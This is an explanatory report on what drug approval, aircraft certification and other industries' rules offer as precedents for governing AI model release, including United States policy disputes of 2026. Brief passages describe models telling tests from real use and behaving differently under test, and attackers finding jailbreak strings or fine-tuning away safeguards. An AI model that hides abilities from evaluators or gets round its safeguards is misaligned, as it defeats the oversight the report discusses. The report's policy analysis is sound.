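# Precedents from other industries for governing the release of AI models

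## Release decisions and how a precedent can be tested

The governance of AI model release covers the laws and company practices that determine whether a developer may make a model available to others, on what terms, and who is responsible for any resulting harm. Many of its ideas come from older industries. The White House has compared it to drug approval, and others have called for a regulator like the one for aviation. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, notes that the United States already has a Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an Environmental Protection Agency, and argues that it now needs a commission for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a precedent from finance, FINRA, the private body that polices American brokerage firms under government supervision.

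*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that countries without a general AI statute govern the technology through regimes built for other purposes. Chile's consumer protection agency, for example, issued a recommendation on AI transparency. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert interviewed for the paper.

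### Models, weights and release

A general-purpose AI model is a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The finished weights are stored in a computer file. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. New laws mostly apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and usually define them by the amount of computation used in training and the size of the developer.

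A model is only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is part of this surrounding system, so someone who copies only the weights does not get the filter.

Releasing a model means making it available outside its developer. The researcher Irene Solaiman described a gradient that runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights to fully open models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes her work as describing a tradeoff between control and openness at each point on the gradient. Near the closed end, a developer picks its users one by one. In June 2026, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and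 Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can then enforce rules of use, watch for abuse and cut off users. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement structured access. Hosting also lets a company give some users capabilities that others don't get. OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model in September 2026 but kept the strongest hacking abilities for a limited group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

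An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that availability differs from practical access, because a person who downloads a large model also needs the computing hardware and skill to run it. A release rule can also come too late to cover some important uses, because companies use new models themselves before anyone else does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages with separate precautions.

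Models keep changing after release. Developers update hosted models by fine-tuning them (training them further on selected data) and by connecting them to databases of recent facts. They also add tools such as a web browser or a memory, which turn a model that could only answer questions into an agent that carries out tasks. Performance can rise even when the weights stay the same, since many current models solve harder problems when given more computing time per question. Outsiders who have the weights can fine-tune away the safeguards. Through distillation, a developer can train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples, so some of a hosted model's abilities can spread even if its weights are never released.

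### What a release rule has to settle

Whoever writes a release rule has to say which models it covers. Someone has to test those models, whether the developer, a private firm or a government laboratory. Someone has to decide what result counts as safe enough, and who gets access first while doubts remain. After release, someone has to monitor the model, report incidents and decide whether to withdraw it. If the model does harm, the law has to determine who pays.

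American policy in 2026 settled some of these questions and left others open. A June executive order set up a framework under which the federal government may vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. Participation is voluntary, O'Brien reported. The framework provides a tester and a deadline. The administration completed it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not look up what result would count as safe enough.

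Mechanisms borrowed from other industries tend to address only some of the questions about releasing a model. Drug approval mainly determines who judges the tests and by what standard, while liability law covers compensation for harm. A proposal for "an FDA for AI" may therefore leave open how people would be compensated and who may use a model during testing.

### The form of the argument

People who argue from precedent reason that rule R should work for AI because it worked in industry A, which resembles AI in some respect.

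A precedent can fail because the rule did not work in the industry it came from. The United States long restricted the export of encryption, the mathematics and software that keep messages secret. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, judges that the controls failed to stop the spread of either the knowledge or the programs. This is a warning for AI, which closely resembles encryption in being a digital good with civilian and military uses. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

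An argument from precedent also fails when the earlier approach worked but AI differs from the earlier case in a way that matters. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had real but uneven success, and they focused on physical things that inspectors can count or detect: fissile material, test explosions and missiles. Model weights, by contrast, are a file. Some scholars have responded by looking for a physical equivalent in AI chips, which Hatz (2025) discusses in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works. These scholars concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

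A precedent therefore needs to resemble AI in the features that make the rule work. AI differs from nuclear weapons in dozens of ways, but most of them do not matter for any particular rule. Hatz goes further and defends comparisons between very unlike fields. The works she reviewed also used nuclear history to supply concepts, warn about what would fail, and justify discussing ambitious proposals, and none of those uses requires a close match. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not justify copying a nuclear rule.

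### Four questions for each precedent

Much of the trouble with borrowed rules comes down to four questions:

1. Can the regulated thing be defined and held fixed?
2. Can the harm be measured before release?
3. Can a release be undone?
4. Can the overseer see enough, and act independently of the maker?

Legal definitions have often failed to keep up with changing technology. In the 1990s, American export thresholds for "high-performance computers" were set as if computing would change far less than it did. The Outer Space Treaty's drafters did not anticipate a later Soviet system that could position nuclear weapons in space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, calls this problem governance misspecification, meaning that a law's terms no longer match its purpose. AI is highly vulnerable to this problem because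 a training-compute threshold is a poor measure of a model that improves through new tools or longer computing time, and a test result applies only to the version tested.

Testing a model before release depends on agreement about what to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says this is more contested for AI than for drugs or aircraft, which have clinical endpoints (the outcomes by which drug trials judge success) and airworthiness standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Testers of open-weight models must also consider how other people will alter them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)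 calls for assessing what such a model could do after malicious fine-tuning, and adds that there is still no rigorous way to estimate the worst case.

Whether a release can be undone depends almost entirely on where the weights are. In June 2026 Anthropic took its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. A developer can't withdraw a model this way once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that build on them then hold the main remaining levers. Precedents that rely on recall or grounding therefore suit hosted models far better than open ones.

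Oversight requires information, and AI developers hold most of it. The public and policymakers know little about how companies build and test their most advanced models, and less about models used only inside the companies. Overseers also need independence, but they may depend on the maker for staff, data or fees, or come under pressure from politicians. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American government's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Sunstein would prefer an independent commission for this reason, but thinks Congress probably lacks the authority to create one after recent Supreme Court decisions.

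### How good the evidence is

The claim that R worked in industry A is causal, and the evidence for it varies widely in strength.

Randomised experiments give the best evidence of a rule's effects. If a regulator drew lots to decide which firms must follow a rule, later differences between the two groups would be due to the rule or to chance, and a large enough experiment could largely rule out chance. Regulators seldom do this. Drug regulation involves many randomised trials, but they test whether drugs work, not how the legal duty to run trials has affected public health.

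Comparisons between countries or periods are the next best test. Vermeer recounts one from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, worried about the risks, and agreed to a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. Laboratories everywhere kept to it until 1975, when a conference of about 140 people at Asilomar, California, settled on restrictions under which the work could continue. In 2015 scientists called for a similar pause on heritable changes to human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have produced the first gene-edited babies. By then more people had a stake, more money was involved, and the dispute had widened from laboratory safety to ethics, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed to the different outcome.

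Accident investigators can often use wreckage and records to establish how a particular crash happened and which inspection missed the fault. They learn much less about how often the same inspection prevents a crash, because they investigate only after one has happened.

Trends are the weakest evidence, though people cite them most readily. President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens of countries have since had the means to build them, but by Vermeer's count only ten have acquired any. The non-proliferation treaty of 1968 may explain much of this, but so may military alliances, the expense of a weapons programme, and fear of attack. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, and scholars in Hatz's review warn about drawing conclusions from a single case.

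Even a flawless experiment in another industry would show only that the rule worked there. Whether it would work for AI still depends on how closely AI resembles that industry.

### What comparative studies have found

Several studies set more than one industry beside AI. They rest on expert judgement and case histories, so they are better at finding where a comparison breaks than at proving that a rule will work. Vermeer compares four technologies on characteristics that affect how governments can control them:

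| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that can be controlled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the field at the time of the Asilomar conference, and the "no" for internet risks reflects how the technology looked early on.

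Vermeer concludes that the right precedent depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and tied to physical assets, nuclear governance is a useful precedent. If the risks are minimal, the internet's looser arrangements would be enough. If it is dangerous but cheap, he prefers the precedent of genetic engineering, in which researchers and public bodies work out norms together, and advises against aggressive controls. The present situation falls between these cases. Training a leading model from scratch is very expensive, but downloadable models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

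In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans and colleagues (2025) draw lessons about liability and documentation from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. They regard nuclear energy as the most direct parallel, because a single failure could cause more harm than anyone could compensate. They acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a reactor meltdown. The parallel therefore holds much better for the size of the possible loss than for the ability to estimate it beforehand.

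Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, grouped by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. The choice of analogy affects policy. People who call AI a product turn to product safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act variously treats AI as a product, as infrastructure, and as an intermediary like an online platform. Maas does not think metaphors decide everything. He cites a 2011 study in which people who read of crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing than those who read of it as a "virus", though a majority of both groups favoured policing. He advises asking which features any analogy hides and what other analogy would fit the same facts.

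Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports on case studies that the company commissioned from outside experts in eight fields. Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals rely on strict testing before release, which gives strong assurance but is costly and slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where the systems' surroundings keep changing, regulators use tests more to learn about risk than to trigger enforcement. Microsoft sells AI and so has an interest in the more flexible approach, but the contrast is reasonable. The experts also agreed that early design choices in a testing regime are hard to scale down or undo later, which is a reason not to borrow one hastily.

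## Approval before sale: the drug model

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. Dozens of other regulators, including the European Medicines Agency, also assess new drugs before they are sold elsewhere. Companies can sell most other products without prior approval, and the authorities step in only if something goes wrong.

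Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approach approval regulation. Under their definition, the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Many rules include only one of these steps. A reporting law can make a company test a product without giving anyone the power to stop the sale, and a licence can depend on a fee or a qualification instead of test results.

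### How a drug reaches the market

A company first studies a promising compound in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving the compound to people, it files an Investigational New Drug application, which contains the animal results and a plan for human trials. The trials may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects.

Phase I usually involves 20 to 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, and researchers look for basic toxicity and tolerable doses. In Phase II, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred patients with the disease and look for side effects and early signs that it works. Phase III enrols roughly 300 to 3,000 patients. Researchers normally assign them randomly to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment, so that any difference between the groups is unlikely to have a cause other than the drug.

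The company then sends the FDA a new drug application, a large dossier of trial results, manufacturing data and draft labelling. Reviewers have six to ten months to decide, during which they can inspect sites and check the company's claims. The label states what the drug is for, how much to take and what can go wrong. The label is based on the trials, so the uses the company may advertise depend on what it tested.

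The maker carries the burden of proof at every stage. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, and the FDA does not have to show that it is dangerous.

The power to refuse also changes what companies do before they apply. Firms would usually sell on less evidence than the regulator wants, so the veto leads them to run more trials, and to run them the way the regulator prefers. Because drug companies earn most from their newest products, even a profitable firm will soon need the FDA's approval again and has good reason to keep its trust. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the system's cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

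### The disasters behind the law

The FDA did not always have this power. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 only let the government inspect medicines that were already on sale and remove bad ones. In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep infections. The company checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested whether it was toxic before the company shipped 633 crates around the country, mainly for children with strep throat. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time the FDA recovered the remaining 234 gallons. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts the case as a warning.

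Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But the FDA had only 60 days to object, and if it did nothing the company could start selling. Companies did not have to prove that the drug worked.

Thalidomide tested this law. Doctors in dozens of countries gave the sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and thousands of children, most of them in Europe, were born with severe malformations. When an American company applied to sell it, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. The application was still pending when the link to birth defects became known. *Certified Safe* counts 17 cases in the United States.

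In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which gave the FDA 180 days to review an application and required clinical trials showing that a drug was effective as well as safe. A drug could no longer go on sale just because a deadline had passed.

Thalidomide is good evidence for checking safety before sale, because the countries that allowed the drug suffered far more harm than the United States, which held it up. It is weaker evidence for the requirement Congress added in 1962 that manufacturers prove a drug works. Frances Kelsey of the FDA blocked thalidomide under the old law, and the drug was dangerous rather than ineffective.

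### What approval costs and prevents

In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the losses caused by the 1962 law. He used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs would have reached the American market without it, then compared the prediction with what happened. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed nearly all of the fall to the law. He concluded that patients lost far more by missing good drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones.

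Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. Drug research became less productive in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States, which suggests that the law caused part of it. Critics also doubted that a count of new drugs measured what patients had lost, because some of the missing drugs might have been ineffective or barely different from existing ones.

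Some opponents of regulation argue that delays in approval cause deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against AI licensing, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The essay cites expert estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Such estimates depend on guesses about how quickly doctors would have prescribed the drugs. A full account would also subtract the deaths that the FDA prevented by keeping bad drugs off the market, but prevented deaths are just as hard to observe.

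Faster reviews carry their own risk. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees to the FDA, and the agency committed to finishing reviews by set deadlines. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, though withdrawals were so rare that the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 27.8. They were also more likely to receive the FDA's strongest warning later on. The study was not an experiment, and the deadline may not explain the difference, because drugs with more doubtful evidence may take longer to review. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. Even so, the study is a reason to be wary of any AI law that sets a short review deadline without providing for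 enough reviewers to meet it.

### What a clean test can show

Passing a test sets a limit on how often a product can be expected to fail, and the limit depends on how many tests it passed. Suppose a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

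(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, n trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the drug could still cause liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000. That would be up to 1,000 cases among a million patients, which helps explain why some harms are discovered only after approval.

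The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If testers run 30,000 conversations and find no dangerous answer, the model could still give one in every 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that allows up to 10,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number might be zero, but the test can't show that. To get the bound down to one a day, the testers would need 300 million conversations without a dangerous answer. No drug company could recruit that many patients. Software can generate that many conversations, but judging the answers correctly is harder.

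Deliberate misuse weakens AI's apparent advantage over drugs in testing, because the formula assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the conversations people will have. A strange string of words might get a model to explain how to make a weapon. A random sample of users might not type it once in a billion conversations, but an attacker who finds it will type it every time and can share it with other attackers. For that attacker, the failure rate is close to 100%, whatever the test result. Drugs don't have this problem, because a patient can't search through variations of their own body to find one that the drug will poison.

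Anthropic said it had tested its Fable model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe (Londoño, 2026, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*). Another company then reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and the government restricted the model in June 2026.

Testers can respond by attacking the model themselves, which developers call red-teaming. This finds real flaws, but a failed attack does not yield a bound like 3/n, because nobody knows how the testers' skill and patience compare with those of future attackers. The formula also does not hold if a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it.

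### Where AI fits the drug model poorly

Daniel Carpenter, who led the study of deadlines, is a political scientist and historian of the FDA. He and Ezell argue that drug approval relies on conditions that AI does not yet meet. They take no position on whether drug approval has been good for medicine.

The first difficulty in applying this model to AI is defining the product. A molecule is the same in every pill, so the FDA can combine laboratory results with the experience of thousands of patients. An AI model's risks change when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to software that lets it act. The regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval. A strict rule would keep reviewers permanently busy, while a loose one could leave the model in use very different from the one they approved. It would also be hard to tell how far an incident involving one version is evidence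 about the others.

AI models can also be dangerous before release. A drug that fails its trials mostly goes unused, but thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and its developer may use it internally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would need to approve large training runs, or even the data centres where they take place.

Another problem is deep uncertainty about AI's harms. Many drugs strain the liver, so reviewers know to check for liver damage, and they have standard ways to measure it and good data on where it leads. With AI, experts can name some harms but can't say how likely they are, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with financial stress tests, which examine only the scenarios that people have imagined. The stress tests that regulators ran before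 the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

AI risks may also spread beyond the people who use a model. A bad drug mostly harms those who take it, while a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers harms people who never used it. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and the damage would still reach other countries. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement would matter far more for AI than it does for medicines.

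Carpenter and Ezell also worry about enforcement. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI developers. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to keep their promises once a drug is approved. One study they cite looked at drugs approved in 2008 and found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do follow-up studies.

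Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. Drug law took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in statistics and pharmacology, and they want AI policy to develop in a similar way. Registration and reporting rules would help regulators learn how to define a model and what to measure, and incident reports would show which harms actually occur. Countries could also learn from one another. European drug rules were once weaker than American ones, but Europe raised its standards rather than causing America to lower its own.

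Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a serious weakness in this gradual approach. Drug law advanced after disasters that killed many people but left society able to respond. The worst AI disaster might leave society unable to respond, in which case the strict rules would need to be in place before it happens.

### Designs for an AI gate

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop's *Safe Before Sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, went further and used the FDA as a template for an approval process for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It put the burden of proof on developers but also covered the companies that deploy their models, since they can change the risks. Carpenter and Ezell see the logic of this but note that deployers often lack the skill, money and inside information to test a model properly.

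*Certified Safe* has the most detailed scheme. It takes its structure mainly from aircraft certification, with some elements from drug trials, and would apply only to models above a large threshold of training computation. A new agency would control four stages:

1. Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, the timetable, the capabilities it expects, and its safety and security measures, which the agency verifies.
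2. During training, the agency monitors progress. It specifies what the model must satisfy, in a document called the Certification Basis, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each requirement.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the agency issues a deployment card with the legal conditions of use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe after release.

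The first stage has no close counterpart in drug law, where a company may create a molecule freely and needs permission only to test it on people. This stage exists because a finished model is worth stealing. The scheme could start with approval before sale and add the first stage once theft becomes a bigger worry.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges several gaps in this approach. Nobody has written a complete list of requirements for a safe model, and some of the likely requirements have no reliable experiments to test them. A company could avoid the process by using a model only internally. As algorithms improve, many more models, including safe ones, could cross the computing threshold and leave the agency with more applications than it can handle. Slow reviews would be a particular problem because the field moves so fast. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion weights, and by late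 2023 Mistral-7B outperformed it with 7 billion.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of the AI industry, makes a different proposal in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It wants developers to show what their products are good for as well as whether they are safe. Regulators can't weigh benefits against harms if they have evidence only about the harms. The institute admits that efficacy is harder to test in AI than in medicine. Drug trials have agreed endpoints, but developers of general-purpose models rarely make claims specific enough to check.

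This proposal adopts the requirement in drug law that Peltzman criticised most, proof that a product works. Requiring such proof for models with uses ranging from homework to software could delay useful products without showing much about whether they work. The requirement makes more sense for a narrow claim, such as that a system can pick the best job applicants.

AI Now also values the FDA for the information it produces. The agency requires companies to hand over internal documents, publishes versions of them, and does its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. Doctors and insurers then act as a second check. AI has fewer intermediaries like these, and the user is often an employer, bank or police force that uses the system on other people.

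Licensing had prominent supporters when these works appeared. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that he backed it, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for it that year. But President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report certain test results and did not make release depend on them. President Trump later repealed the order.

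### The American dispute of 2026

The idea returned in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which new models would come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

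The draft order was far milder than that. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked version in which developers could choose to give the government access to a model 90 days before release. It would have extended the testing agreements that the Commerce Department had already signed with leading developers. The White House called off the signing ceremony, planned for 21 May, about three hours before it was due to start. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He also said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him on the morning of the planned signing, reportedly to warn that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement.

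On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which cut the review to a maximum of 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for this review before they release the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order also rules out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

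That last clause was a small concession because, as the legal publication Just Security pointed out, the president could not lawfully have created a licence by order without relying on an existing or new statute.

The order resembles the 1938 drug law more than the 1962 law, because the review is short and a model can be released if the government does nothing. But the 1938 law let the FDA refuse a drug, while the order gives no one the power to refuse a model. The order's review is also narrower, since it tests for hacking ability while a drug review considers any serious harm.

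The government soon found another way to stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led the company to take them offline. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* linked the decision to a jailbreak report from Amazon and objected that it rested on no formal tests or agreed threshold. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared it for general release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* regards this as de facto government approval. The think tank, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but complains that no public rules governed it.

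Officials still rejected the comparison with drugs. "There will not be an FDA for AI," the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told the *Financial Times* on 3 July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’* (2026). He objected to any agency that required "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". But Krishnan was leaving government. Within about two weeks, PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was exploring an AI safety regulator.

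The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of them, based on accounts from people who had attended briefings. During the 30-day review, employees would have limited access to the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It reportedly excludes open-weight models, even though their release can't be reversed.

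The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The federal testing centre was also losing some of its independence. The administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by *The Information*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Federal AI testing has no equivalent of the FDA's public record of what it reviewed, one of the features that AI Now most wanted to copy.

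### Whether approval should be mandatory

The events of 2026 strengthened one argument for a formal gate, that the government may block models anyway. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed and unsuitable for AI, but he thinks the White House's informal version might be worse. The FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and a law passed by Congress would limit its powers. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the export controls lifted, and nobody outside the talks knew what would make its model safe enough.

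A developer that spends an extra month on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, but mandatory approval would hold both to the same requirement. It would also make developers reveal evidence they now keep private. Because only a few companies train frontier models, the regulator would have far fewer applicants than the FDA, at least while training remains expensive.

Even a small number of models can overwhelm a small agency. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who counted six releases in three months. They doubt that the testing centre had the resources to give each a 90-day review. They still support early review, because they expect a government without an orderly process to overreact after the first big AI-enabled attack.

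Opponents also fear that a government would abuse its power to refuse approval. Londoño expects regulators to favour some companies and punish others, and considers this especially dangerous for a product that generates speech. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. These objections apply at least as strongly to secret, informal approval as to a statute, which could require written reasons and allow court appeals.

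Delay also does harm. Software companies can use a strong model to find and fix weaknesses in their own programs, so holding it back leaves them exposed for longer. The comparison with propranolol is fair to that extent, but doctors could eventually establish how many lives propranolol saved and how often it did harm. No one can yet do the same for a frontier model. This weakens the case for copying the FDA's power to approve or reject a product more than the case for copying its demand for evidence. Congress could now require developers to test their models and publish the results, then add a general duty to obtain approval once regulators can define a passing result.

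In the meantime, the Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. This would avoid making every developer wait for permission, but restrictions imposed after release could work only on hosted models.

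## Aircraft certification and the power to ground

An airliner needs government approval before it can carry passengers, much as a drug needs approval before it goes on sale. Aviation regulators can also later ground a whole fleet, sometimes within days of an accident. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that governments hold both powers over frontier models.

### How an airliner reaches service

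In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design, the factory and each finished aircraft separately. The FAA's *How it Works* divides the process into seven phases, starting with a briefing at which the manufacturer describes the aircraft it wants to build.

Early on, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. Most of these are standing airworthiness standards, such as the requirement that the structure withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds. If a design includes a feature that the standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The two sides also agree on how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test, simulation or flight.

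Engineers also work out what would happen if each system on board failed, and grade the result from no safety effect to catastrophic. The grade determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce. A system whose failure could destroy the aircraft has to meet a target of about one such failure in a billion flight hours, while a reading light needs very little analysis.

Once the manufacturer has shown that its design meets every rule, the FAA issues a type certificate. According to GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*, this certificate does not allow any aircraft to operate. To build copies, the manufacturer needs a production certificate, and the FAA audits its quality system before granting one. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*,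 a manufacturer with a production certificate can obtain airworthiness certificates without submitting further proof.

A manufacturer that later makes a major change to the design has to return to the FAA for either a supplemental type certificate or an amendment to the original one, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* gives typical times of three to five years for an amendment and five to nine for a new type. Reviewers concentrate on what has changed, and many unchanged parts can go on meeting the older rules. This avoids much repeated work, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to present a new aircraft as a version of an old one.

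### Directives and groundings

The FAA keeps its authority over an aircraft after certifying it. If it finds an unsafe condition that probably affects other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or replace a part or to operate the aircraft differently, usually by a set deadline. The FAA normally publishes a proposal and invites comments first, but in an emergency it can send the directive straight to the airlines. Most directives let the aircraft keep flying until mechanics do the work.

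A grounding forbids flights until the FAA accepts a remedy. In January 2013 the agency grounded the Boeing 787 after batteries failed on two aircraft within ten days, though nobody had died. The aircraft returned to service that spring with a redesigned battery system. The FAA did not have to cancel the type certificate or prove that Boeing had broken a rule.

Other countries' regulators usually rely heavily on the FAA's certification of American aircraft, but they can still close their airspace to a type they distrust. A manufacturer therefore has to keep the trust of several governments.

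### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, who oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. They can't repeat every calculation behind every design, so the agency lets manufacturers do much of the checking.

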